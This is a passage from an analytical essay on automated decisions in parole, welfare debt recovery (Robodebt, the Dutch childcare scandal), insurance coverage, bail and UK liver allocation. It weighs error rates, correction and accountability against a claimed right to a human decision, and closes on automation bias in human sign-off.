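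After this concession, her right to a human decision resembles the right to a jury trial in countries where a defendant can waive it. The state may not impose a machine's decision on Marsh, but he may choose one. She means this as a moral right, which the law may or may not already grant. The choice is real only if the human alternative is decent. If a man picks the machine because the board is prejudiced, his choice doesn't show that he values recognition less than accuracy, since neither option offered him recognition.

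A prisoner might still choose the machine over an attentive board. If the board wrongly detained 30 of every 100 harmless prisoners and the machine wrongly detained 10, most harmless prisoners would probably give up the board's recognition for a much better chance of going home. Susienka gives no way to weigh recognition against a gain of that size, so her argument is strongest when the board and the machine are about equally accurate.

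Marsh also can't waive other people's claims. Susienka notes that judges have duties of justice and respect to crime victims as well as defendants. If the shopkeeper wants a person to consider what the robbery did to him before anyone decides when Marsh goes free, Marsh's preference for the machine doesn't override his claim.

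## What happens to victims when the automated decision is wrong

Suppose two police forces recorded the same arrest of Marsh and the software counts it twice. His score is 27% instead of 17%, so he stays in prison when he would have been released under the 20% rule. A board member who misreads a file harms one prisoner, but the software repeats this mistake for everyone whose arrest appears in two databases.

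A second opinion may not help Marsh. If two officials review every case independently and each gets one in ten wrong, both will be wrong in about one case in a hundred. If both rely on the same faulty score, the second may repeat all of the first's mistakes, leaving ten cases in a hundred wrong. Marsh would have to discover the double count himself, from a cell, without access to either database. The official who takes his complaint may not know how the software reached 27% and may have no authority to change that figure.

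One advantage of a uniform mistake is that a programmer who finds it can correct every score at once, while nobody could trace and undo the separate misreadings of forty board members. But someone in charge has to want to correct it, and the Australian and Dutch governments let the mistakes continue for years after the first warnings.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The software took the income a person's employers had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time. If the person did not explain the difference, the department treated them as owing a debt.

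For example, a cook might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, $13,000 in all, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She declares everything correctly, but her employer reports that she worked the whole year. The software therefore spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights and counts $500 of income in each, including those in which she earned nothing. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100 (a simplification of the real rules), she appears to have been overpaid by $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $2,600 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to $2,860, although she owes nothing.

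Robodebt used division and subtraction, not AI, and people chose how to use that arithmetic. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, described those choices in its report, which the advocacy group Self Employed Australia reproduces in part in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Compliance officers had previously examined each file and sought information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure, sometimes with evidence of earnings from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. The department also wanted its staff involved as little as possible, because the predicted savings depended on it.

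Before the Robodebt scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each financial year. By late 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. According to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

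Officials had plenty of warning. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which tied benefits to what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

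Staff who noticed errors could do little about them. A whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that a person or her employer had already supplied. When Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, learned in January 2017 that a long-serving employee had told a journalist about incorrect debts, he dictated within 15 minutes a response that did not address the errors. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, as Beach recounts, but the department kept using it against everyone else.

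People took out loans, sold their cars and spent their savings to pay, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. The New Daily (2023) reports that Rhys Cauzzo took his own life about ten weeks after a debt collection company began to pursue him for $17,000. Debt collectors had sent him six letters and called him 13 times. The department later reduced the debt to zero. RNZ (2023) reports that the inquiry knew of at least three suicides as a result of the policy and was confident that there had been others. Officials looked for mistakes in individual cases, although the mistake was in the scheme's rule. The deaths may have led them to review the particular files, but the Commission's report, quoted in AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, says that the deaths did not lead either department to review the scheme.

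The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after it began. It wrote off the debts and refunded about $746 million. Holding anyone accountable took much longer. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, another Federal Court judge, Murphy (2021), approved a $112 million settlement and called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He was inclined to see a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

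The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, including many that the class action's lawyers had never seen. Those documents were the basis for a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The claim did not go to trial because the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, which Beach approved in June 2026.

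The Commission also referred six people to the national anti-corruption body, NACC. In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to its investigators can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal forward in 2015 and later became prime minister.

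### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, human officials applied the most damaging rule. The Tax Administration paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to show afterwards that they had paid their own share. If a parent could not document part of that share, officials reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not prove the last €200 of her share might have to repay all €12,000. Officials read the law this way for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld their reading until October 2019.

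The Tax Administration also used a machine-learning risk-classification model, which Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). From 2013, the model compared applications with past examples of correct and incorrect ones and gave each a risk score. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high. One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

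Officials used the model to help choose whom to check, and how they and judges read the law determined what a failed check would cost. Many parents also came under suspicion without the model, because investigators treated everyone who used a particular childminding agency as a likely fraudster. A better model would have sent different families into the same process. It might have spared many foreign nationals, which matters, but the families checked instead would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

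Families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, and some lost their homes or jobs. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The authorities placed more than a thousand of their children in care. Statistics Netherlands compared the families with similar ones and found no sign that the benefits affair had made removal more likely, although press accounts often present these removals as a result of the scandal.

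Correction was also slow in the Dutch case. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 parents in a single investigation, but the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials did not publish its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, until December 2020. The committee found fault with the Tax Administration, ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next one, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the Tax Administration. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician in Australia, contrasted the Dutch resignations with the Australian government's failure to sanction a single minister. He had a partisan reason to draw the contrast, but it was accurate. Even so, the Dutch cabinet's collective resignation did not establish what each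 minister had done.

### American health insurers and nH Predict

Official inquiries have established most of the facts in both of those cases, but the litigation over American health insurers has not reached that stage. Older Americans can get their public health cover through a private plan, called Medicare Advantage, and after a hospital stay the plan decides how long to pay for a nursing home or rehabilitation. In November 2023 the families of two dead members sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of the members' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

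The company denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions rest on federal criteria and the terms of the plan. But internal documents allegedly show that managers set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected, according to a report by the medical news site STAT that InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats. On a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. No court has yet found that the report is right, but if it is, employees had very little room to disagree with the algorithm, even if the company called it a guide.

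The plaintiffs also allege that the algorithm has a "90% error rate", the most quoted number in the case, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Their complaint bases this on the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't measure how many of all the denials were wrong. Patients have to appeal to prove a denial wrong, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of members do. If both figures were correct, then of every 100,000 patients whose care the insurer refused to cover, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. The other 99,800 would go without care or pay for it themselves, and nobody would know how many of them had been entitled to coverage.

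In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (HMP Global, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents on how the algorithm works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The order does not decide the merits of the case. A later *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action.

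In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs object that the company could have raised it months earlier (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). A similar suit accuses another insurer, Humana, of misusing the same tool, and a judge allowed part of it to proceed in August 2025, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Nearly three years after the first suit, the plaintiffs have won access to documents, but no court has decided whether the algorithm wrongly ended anyone's care.

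### Whether anyone is responsible

On a common view, a person is morally responsible for a harm only if she controlled what caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze explains how automation can undermine both conditions. If a system decides without anyone's approval, nobody directly controls the decision, and if nobody can predict what the system will do, nobody knows enough to meet the second condition. Goetze adds that large organisations divide the work among so many people that each may bear only a small part of the responsibility.

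Andreas Matthias first argued in 2004 that when machines keep learning after they leave the factory, sometimes no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can say how it will behave, so the operator is at fault for misusing it and the manufacturer is at fault for describing it wrongly. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may behave in ways that neither could foresee. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or accept this responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that blaming the programmer or the commander would be unfair if the machine really made its own choice, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless.

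Neither argument applies to Robodebt. The software did not use machine learning, and simple arithmetic would have predicted the cook's $2,600 debt. Officials designed the rule, and they knew or could easily have found out what was wrong with it. But for years it looked as if nobody was to blame, because officials hid advice from the Ombudsman and lawyers could not get the documents. Victims lacked evidence of who was responsible, which from their position is hard to distinguish from nobody being responsible.

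The Dutch model is a better test, because it learned from examples and the official who received a high score could not see the reasons for it. She may well have lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires, but her superiors did not lack it in the same way. Somebody decided that nationality could be a factor, and somebody decided that the people checking files did not need to know why the model had selected those files. The Dutch case mostly illustrates Goetze's point about large organisations, since four branches of the state contributed and each could blame the others.

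Johannes Himmelreich replied to Sparrow in 2019 that commanders have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm the weapons do, because commanders decide whether to send them. The same argument applies to benefits offices. A minister who can stop a scheme controls whether it goes on harming people, even if he has never seen an individual file. To be responsible for that harm, he also needs to know about it. Officials may honestly fail to foresee a system's first hundred mistakes, but once someone has shown them those mistakes, keeping the system running is their own decision. Beach writes that if the lack of a legal basis for Robodebt was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. Most responsibility gaps in public administration should therefore be short, provided complaints reach someone who can act on them.

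Peter Königs asked in 2022 when exactly a responsibility gap would occur and why anyone should worry about one. His first question is fair. A department that deploys a system without testing it is negligent, so it is responsible for the harm and there is no gap. A large share of real failures are of this kind. In the nH Predict litigation, someone would be responsible on either side's account: the staff, if they made each coverage decision as the company says, or their managers, if they told staff to follow the system's projection as the plaintiffs say.

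A real gap needs a more unusual case, such as one where the parole department tests its system thoroughly, hires independent experts to check it, and still fails to notice that the system treats one prison's old-fashioned forms as a sign of danger. Marsh, who comes from that prison, stays locked up for a year before anyone finds out. Probably nobody deserves blame. Königs would add that people often suffer harm that is nobody's fault, as in storms and accidents that no one could have prevented. But the state chose to run the system for its own purposes and used it to lock Marsh up, so it owes him more than it owes a storm victim. It can owe him a great deal, including compensation, even if nobody was culpable.

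Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In a 2021 article he argues that responsibility covers several practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising someone's character and imposing sanctions, and that people can adapt some of them to machines. Engineers can correct a system or switch it off when it does harm. But switching Robodebt off in 2019 only stopped new demands and did nothing else for the people it had already pursued. They wanted to know who had decided to treat them as cheats, a question that can be answered only by identifying people.

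Goetze proposes that people take responsibility even when nobody can fairly blame them. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window apologise, explain what happened and pay for the glass. Goetze thinks developers and the institutions that use their systems have a similar relationship to the systems' decisions. They should explain the decisions, apologise for mistakes and put them right, and replace any system whose decisions they can't explain. Goetze also mentions Helen Nissenbaum's proposal from the 1990s to make software developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even when they have done nothing wrong.

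The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that where government uses automated decisions, people should have a clear route to review, the department's website should carry a plain-language explanation, and the rules and algorithms should be published so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. These measures would have helped the cook contest her debt. They might not have stopped officials who were prepared to mislead an Ombudsman, since Australia already had an Ombudsman, a tribunal and an information commissioner, and the Commission found all of them ineffective.

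### Less outrage, and nobody to apologise

Victims often depend on other people's anger to get a wrong corrected, and that anger may be weaker when an algorithm made the decision. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

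The participants have a point, because an algorithm doesn't despise women, just as it doesn't despise Marsh. But a woman who loses a job because of an algorithm has lost as much as if a prejudiced interviewer had turned her down, and the company may have had a better chance of preventing the loss, since it could have tested the algorithm in advance. If a jury reasons as the participants did, she is less likely to receive compensation. Companies would then have a financial reason to let software discriminate for them, in addition to the fact that people who delegate are sometimes treated more leniently when things go wrong.

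Hiring vignettes are very different from a national scandal, and Robodebt provoked a great deal of anger. The Commission called the criticism in early 2017 "deafening". Much of it was about ministers and officials, whose motives people could see, which fits Bigman's explanation. The scheme still ran for almost three more years. Its victims had plenty of public sympathy, but no one in authority would admit that the debts had no legal basis.

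Such an admission also separates an apology from an expression of regret. Someone who apologises accepts that she did the thing and that it was wrong. A program can print "sorry" on a letter, but if the arguments about machine judgment are right, it has no wrongdoing to accept. An official who believes that the system made the decision can be sorry that it happened, as a bystander might be. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that Morrison apologised for Robodebt in June 2020. His government settled the class action five months later without admitting liability, so victims could reasonably wonder what he had apologised for.

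Punishment can convey the same message when an apology doesn't. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. When the corruption findings came out in 2026 with no referral to prosecutors, she called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026). The decision may well have been correct, since prosecutors need admissible evidence. But an institution that keeps few records of who decided what will often leave prosecutors with too little evidence, which harms victims again long after the original mistake.

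Money is easier to provide, but compensation schemes can bring back the burden of proof that caused the trouble. The Dutch government tried to avoid this by promising €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, whatever their loss. Parents who had lost more had to document it, and many waited years for an assessment. Under the Australian settlement, people who repaid an unlawful debt can take $1,750 without evidence. Those who repaid nothing get $1,000, but only if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone who wants more must submit an individual claim, with a cap of $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. That leaves an average of roughly $3,500 each after the company that funded part of the litigation takes its $35 million.

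The settlement also covers relatives who became ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. They can't take a fixed payment and must be assessed individually. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says their payments should begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

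## How the stakes change the case for caution

The Australian government eventually repaid most of the money it took through Robodebt, but nobody can give Marsh back four years in prison, or give a dead patient the liver that went to someone else. Many people conclude that machines should play a smaller role in decisions when more is at stake. Susienka holds a version of this view, because she thinks that failing to show someone respect matters more when his liberty or health depends on the result. But a wrong answer also matters more in those cases, so if a system makes fewer mistakes than people do, it helps most where a mistake would do the most harm.

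High stakes may also lead decision-makers to delegate to a machine for a worse reason. In the charity experiment, participants delegated to the AI slightly more often when the donation was real.

### Weighing errors against the loss of a human decision

The following simple model, with made-up numbers, illustrates how these considerations combine. Suppose people get a certain kind of decision wrong at a rate *p_H*, and a machine does so at a rate *p_M*. Appeal bodies and auditors catch and reverse a share *c_H* of the people's errors and a share *c_M* of the machine's. An error that nobody reverses does the affected person harm of size *L*. When the machine decides, that person also loses *R* because no person made the decision, whether or not the decision is right.

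On average, a human decision costs him *p_H*(1 − *c_H*)*L*, and a machine decision costs him *p_M*(1 − *c_M*)*L* + *R*. The machine is therefore better only if

[*p_H*(1 − *c_H*) − *p_M*(1 − *c_M*)] × *L* > *R*.

Suppose people are wrong in 10% of cases and the machine in 6%. Reviewers reverse half of the people's errors but only a tenth of the machine's, because officials trust the system and can't see how it reached its answers. That leaves 5.0% of human decisions wrong and uncorrected, against 5.4% of the machine's. The machine is therefore the worse choice although it makes fewer mistakes, even if nobody cares about having a human decision. Reviewers would have to reverse one in six of its errors for the two rates to be equal.

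| Errors that reviewers reverse | People's uncorrected errors | Machine's uncorrected errors | When the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of people's, 10% of the machine's | 5.0% | 5.4% | Never |
| 50% of people's, 30% of the machine's | 5.0% | 4.2% | If *R* is below 0.8% of *L* |
| None | 10.0% | 6.0% | If *R* is below 4% of *L* |

Even a figure as small as 0.8% matters, because everyone bears *R*, while only a few people suffer an uncorrected error. In 1,000 cases, the machine in the second row spares eight people such an error, but all 1,000 go without a human decision. For Marsh, 0.8% of four years is about 12 days. If he would rather spend 12 extra days in prison than have no person decide his case, the board is better for him. Some prisoners would make that trade, and others would think it absurd.

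The model leaves a lot out. It treats a wrongful release and a wrongful detention as equally bad, which few people believe. It also assumes that a human board always gives prisoners the consideration they would not get from a machine. If the board really considers only half of them, the average prisoner loses only half of *R* when the machine replaces it.

Whether higher stakes count for or against the machine depends on how *R* changes as *L* grows. If *R* stays the same however much is at stake, a large enough *L* will always favour the machine, provided it leaves fewer errors uncorrected. If *R* is a fixed share of *L*, the size of the stakes makes no difference, and for a given share the choice depends on error rates and correction. With *R* at 0.5% of *L*, the machine in the second row is better for both parking fines and prison sentences, and with *R* at 1% it is worse for both.

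*R* could also grow faster than *L*, in which case high stakes would favour human decision-makers. Susienka seems to have something like this in mind. She expects a right to a human decision to cover matters of liberty, health and relationships, and presumably nobody wrongs a library user by letting software calculate his fine. So *R* is close to nothing for the fine and substantial for a prison sentence. But it is hard to see why *R* should keep growing faster than *L* once the stakes are already serious. *R* isn't obviously a larger share of *L* for a man facing twenty years than for a man facing ten. For serious decisions, it is reasonable to guess that the share is fixed, which makes correction more important than the length of the sentence.

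### Four parts of "high stakes"

People call a decision high-stakes for several reasons, which affect the result differently. One is severity (the size of *L*), which matters only in the ways just described.

If nobody can undo a wrong decision, *c_H* and *c_M* both fall to zero, as in the last row of the table, and the machine is the better choice unless *R* is more than 4% of *L*. The people in this example had an advantage only because reviewers caught more of their errors, and that advantage disappears when errors are caught too late to correct. Irreversibility is a common reason for keeping machines out, but here it favors the machine. Supporters of autonomous weapons reason similarly when they say accurate machines could spare civilians.

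The answer changes if reviewers can catch errors before the decision takes effect, which is partly why American law requires extra safeguards before a death sentence. But a correction can come too late to help much. If an appeal frees Marsh after one year, he avoids the other three years of his sentence, but if the appeal takes four years, he will already have served all of it.

A system with a 6% error rate might make about 60 unrelated mistakes in 1,000 cases, or it might have a 6% chance of a fault that makes all 1,000 answers wrong. The expected number of mistakes is 60 either way, so the formula treats the two systems alike. A department still has good reason to fear the second more, because 1,000 wrongly detained prisoners would overwhelm any appeal body. But one repair can also correct every case, as with the double-counted arrests. A shared fault therefore raises *c_M* if someone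 in charge acts on the complaints and lowers it if nobody does.

Uncertainty about the machine's error rate makes testing valuable, even though it doesn't change the average. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the true rate is 3% and a one-in-four chance that it is 15%, which still averages 6%. If reviewers reverse only a tenth of the machine's errors, an expected 5.4% of its decisions will be wrong and uncorrected, compared with 5.0% of the board's, so a department that has to choose now should keep its board. If a trial can reveal the true rate first, the department can adopt the machine when the rate is 3%, leaving 2.7% of decisions wrong and uncorrected, and keep the board when it is 15%. It can then expect about 3.3%, which is lower than if it had committed to either option from the start.

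That calculation ignores harm during the trial and assumes the trial reveals the system's errors. A parole department never learns what the prisoners it detained would have done if released. Rare decisions are also hard to test because they provide few cases, and even a system that makes no mistakes in 300 test cases could plausibly have an error rate of 1%. A department may therefore know least about its system's errors in the decisions where they do the most damage.

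### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence for delegating high-stakes decisions concerns bail. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial, and the decision depends largely on predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning system on New York City cases and compared its choices with the judges'.

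The comparison was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers used the fact that some judges release many more people than others, although their cases are much alike. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and had the system pick the riskiest of them to jail until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would have. Then they compared the two sets of results. They had to match the jailing rates because a judge who jails more people will see less crime however bad her forecasts are.

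In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the system could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" in the New York figures means failing to return to court, because judges were supposed to consider only that risk under state law. Kleinberg and colleagues attributed part of the problem to judges treating "noise", meaning details unrelated to risk, as useful information.

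This is a serious challenge to keeping machines out of high-stakes decisions. By the upper estimate, judges could have released about 42 of every 100 people they jailed without increasing missed court dates. A bail hearing often lasts only minutes, so many defendants would lose little human consideration if a machine decided instead.

But these are the most favourable results of a simulation in which no defendant appealed and no official had to explain a forecast. They estimate the error rates in the formula but provide little evidence about how errors would be corrected. Judges may also have had aims that the system ignored, such as keeping a parent with her children. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the gains depend on specifying which outcomes matter and on how predictions are used in decisions.

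The US Justice Department circulated a digest of the study, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, cited the bail results in a later paper, where he accused the justice system of treating the same type of defendant very differently from one judge to another. American courts, however, have generally given judges the scores and left the decision to them. The economist Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions made with and without a recommendation for defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Judges were more lenient when the system recommended leniency. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected them from blame if a defendant they released committed a violent crime. A system can change decisions in this way even if it doesn't improve judges' forecasts, and the New York simulation can't predict the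 result.

### The UK's liver transplant score

In bail, a cautious state could release more people, but there are too few donated livers for every patient who needs one. Most countries rank patients mainly by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. In the UK, a transplant centre that received a liver used to choose among its own patients. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared this arrangement with ranking by need, by likely outcome and by the years of life a transplant would add. In the simulation, ranking by added years reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life overall.

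Since March 2018, a computer has ranked adult patients nationally for most livers from brain-dead donors. The aim, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, is to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit. The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It estimates how much of the next five years the patient would live with this liver and how much without it, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. Her surgeons can decline a liver that doesn't suit her, and the offer then goes to another patient.

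No surgeon could compare every patient in the country in the few hours available, so the case for delegation is strong. But the five-year limit is a moral decision. In an invented example, a woman of 25 would live three more years without a transplant and a man of 62 would live one and a half. The model predicts that with the liver she would live 4.8 of the next five years and he would live 4.4. Her score is the difference, 1.8 years, and his is 2.9, so he comes first. If she would actually live 35 years with the liver and he would live 13, she would gain 32 years and he would gain 11.5. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), from a group of patient organisations, objects that the five-year period underestimates the benefit to younger patients. Counting whole lifetimes would help younger patients, but older patients would then seldom come first, and they could complain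 of discrimination too.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. In 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60. Younger patients had waited longer even before the score was introduced, but the gap had grown. In a letter to the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) criticised the score's results and called for transparency.

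The score moved livers from younger to older patients, but it also evened out death rates across age groups, which suggests that the old arrangement had been failing older patients. Some of what younger patients lost was an advantage they may not have deserved. Other younger patients lost something the score doesn't measure, because a forecast of survival gives no weight to how bad the years of waiting are. People with primary sclerosing cholangitis, which scars the bile ducts, are often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties and can spend years waiting. Patients describe that time as "years lost" in PSC Support's *NLOS*.

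Waiting-list deaths fell in the score's first two years, but the longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, completed in October 2025, compares patients by the year they joined the list. Before the score, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival in the first year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly. The comparison can't isolate the score's effect, because the pandemic disrupted the scheme for months and donors and patients change over time. It shows no sign of a disaster for patients as a whole, but it doesn't clearly prove a lasting gain. An overall death rate also can't establish whether the ranking is fair to a particular age group.

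The scheme also shows that institutions correct some mistakes much faster than others. In September 2019, an update for kidneys and pancreases brought an untested change into the liver system, which altered how many patients the computer named for offers. Staff removed it after eight days. Problems in the design took much longer to fix. NHS Blood and Transplant reported in 2021 that statisticians had got unexpected results when they tried to update the score, and had traced them to which year's patients the model used as its baseline. The liver advisory group agreed on a different baseline that spring, but the updated estimates took effect only in October 2022. PSC Support complains that other agreed changes had still not happened after more than five years.

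In the model's terms, *c_M* was high for a software fault and low for a questionable rule, as in Robodebt. Individual patients could do little about either. They often didn't understand their priority and had no way to query it. PSC Support backs a draft review's recommendations for an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores and an end to using age without adjustment. It wants centres to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, at least until a revised system has proved fair, but it does not ask for surgeons to take back every decision. Surgeons have used their freedom to allocate those livers to help some patients whom the score put at a disadvantage.

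The review committee finished its work at the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-signed the critical letter to the Lancet.

### If respect is a right

In the model, enough accuracy can outweigh the loss of a human decision. Someone who thinks Marsh has a right to a human decision will reject that. A state may not convict people without trial, even if a statistical test would produce fewer wrongful convictions. Someone who defends Marsh's right thinks that, likewise, the state may not skip the parole board because a machine has a better record. On this view, respect limits what the state may do to Marsh in pursuit of good results, so respect doesn't belong in the formula.

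The state therefore first has to ask whether people have a right to have a person make the decision. If they do, a machine may not make it without the affected person's consent, however few of its errors go uncorrected. The formula can still help to choose between ways of having people decide, such as a board that sees a risk score and one that doesn't. High stakes help determine which decisions the right covers, but once the right applies, raising the stakes further doesn't strengthen the case for using a machine.

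The strict version of the right to a human decision is hard to accept. In the earlier example, a machine wrongly detained 20 fewer of every 100 harmless prisoners than the board did. Under the strict version, those 20 would stay in prison so that a person could decide each case, but they also have a right not to be imprisoned for nothing. A defender can reply that an honest mistake after a fair hearing doesn't violate that right, but the distinction may not matter to a man who spends four more years in a cell.

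In a more plausible version, a large enough gain overrides the right. Suppose a machine may decide only if it prevents at least ten uncorrected errors per 100 decisions. The machine in the second row of the table would fail because it prevents fewer than one, while a machine that spared 20 of every 100 prisoners a wrongful detention would pass. Ten is arbitrary, and anyone who defends such a threshold has to explain why nine would not be enough. Susienka's position is closer to this version than to the strict one, because she speaks of a right but accepts that trade-offs may sometimes be the best option. She leaves the public to decide, through debate, which decisions the right covers and what risks to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI.

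The right is also easier to defend when the state imposes something on a person than when it divides a scarce good. The board keeps Marsh in prison, and it can give him a proper hearing without taking anything comparable from another prisoner. No patient has a claim to a particular liver. If surgeons would save fewer lives by choosing themselves than by following the score, other patients die so that a human can decide. So someone could consistently insist that a person decide Marsh's parole and let a computer rank the patients, even though the patients have more to lose.

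## Human sign-off and the right to a human decision

If Marsh has a right to have a person decide whether he stays in prison, his parole department can try to satisfy that right with little extra work by keeping the risk-assessment system and having a board member approve each recommendation. She then signs every decision, but she makes it only if she considers the case herself and would sometimes reject the recommendation. Research on how people work with automated advice suggests that they often don't do this.

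### Why people approve what the screen shows

One reason is automation bias, which psychologists first studied in cockpits. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes two early experiments. In one, which Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, people flew a simulator with or without a computer aid that warned them of problems. Those without the aid noticed 97% of certain problems, while those with it noticed only 59% of the same problems when the aid failed to announce them. In the other, a small NASA study from 1992, an electronic checklist suggested that flight crews shut down one engine, although the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the suggested engine, but only a quarter of those with a paper checklist did. Recordings showed that the crews with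 the electronic checklist discussed much less information before they acted.

A parole board could make either kind of mistake. If the system doesn't mention the shopkeeper's letter, the board might not look for it. If the screen shows "detain", the board might follow that recommendation even though the file lists the same arrest twice.

Checking also takes time. A board member with 40 files and four hours has six minutes for each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. If the figure is right, the doctors who signed the refusals could not have read most of the patients' files.

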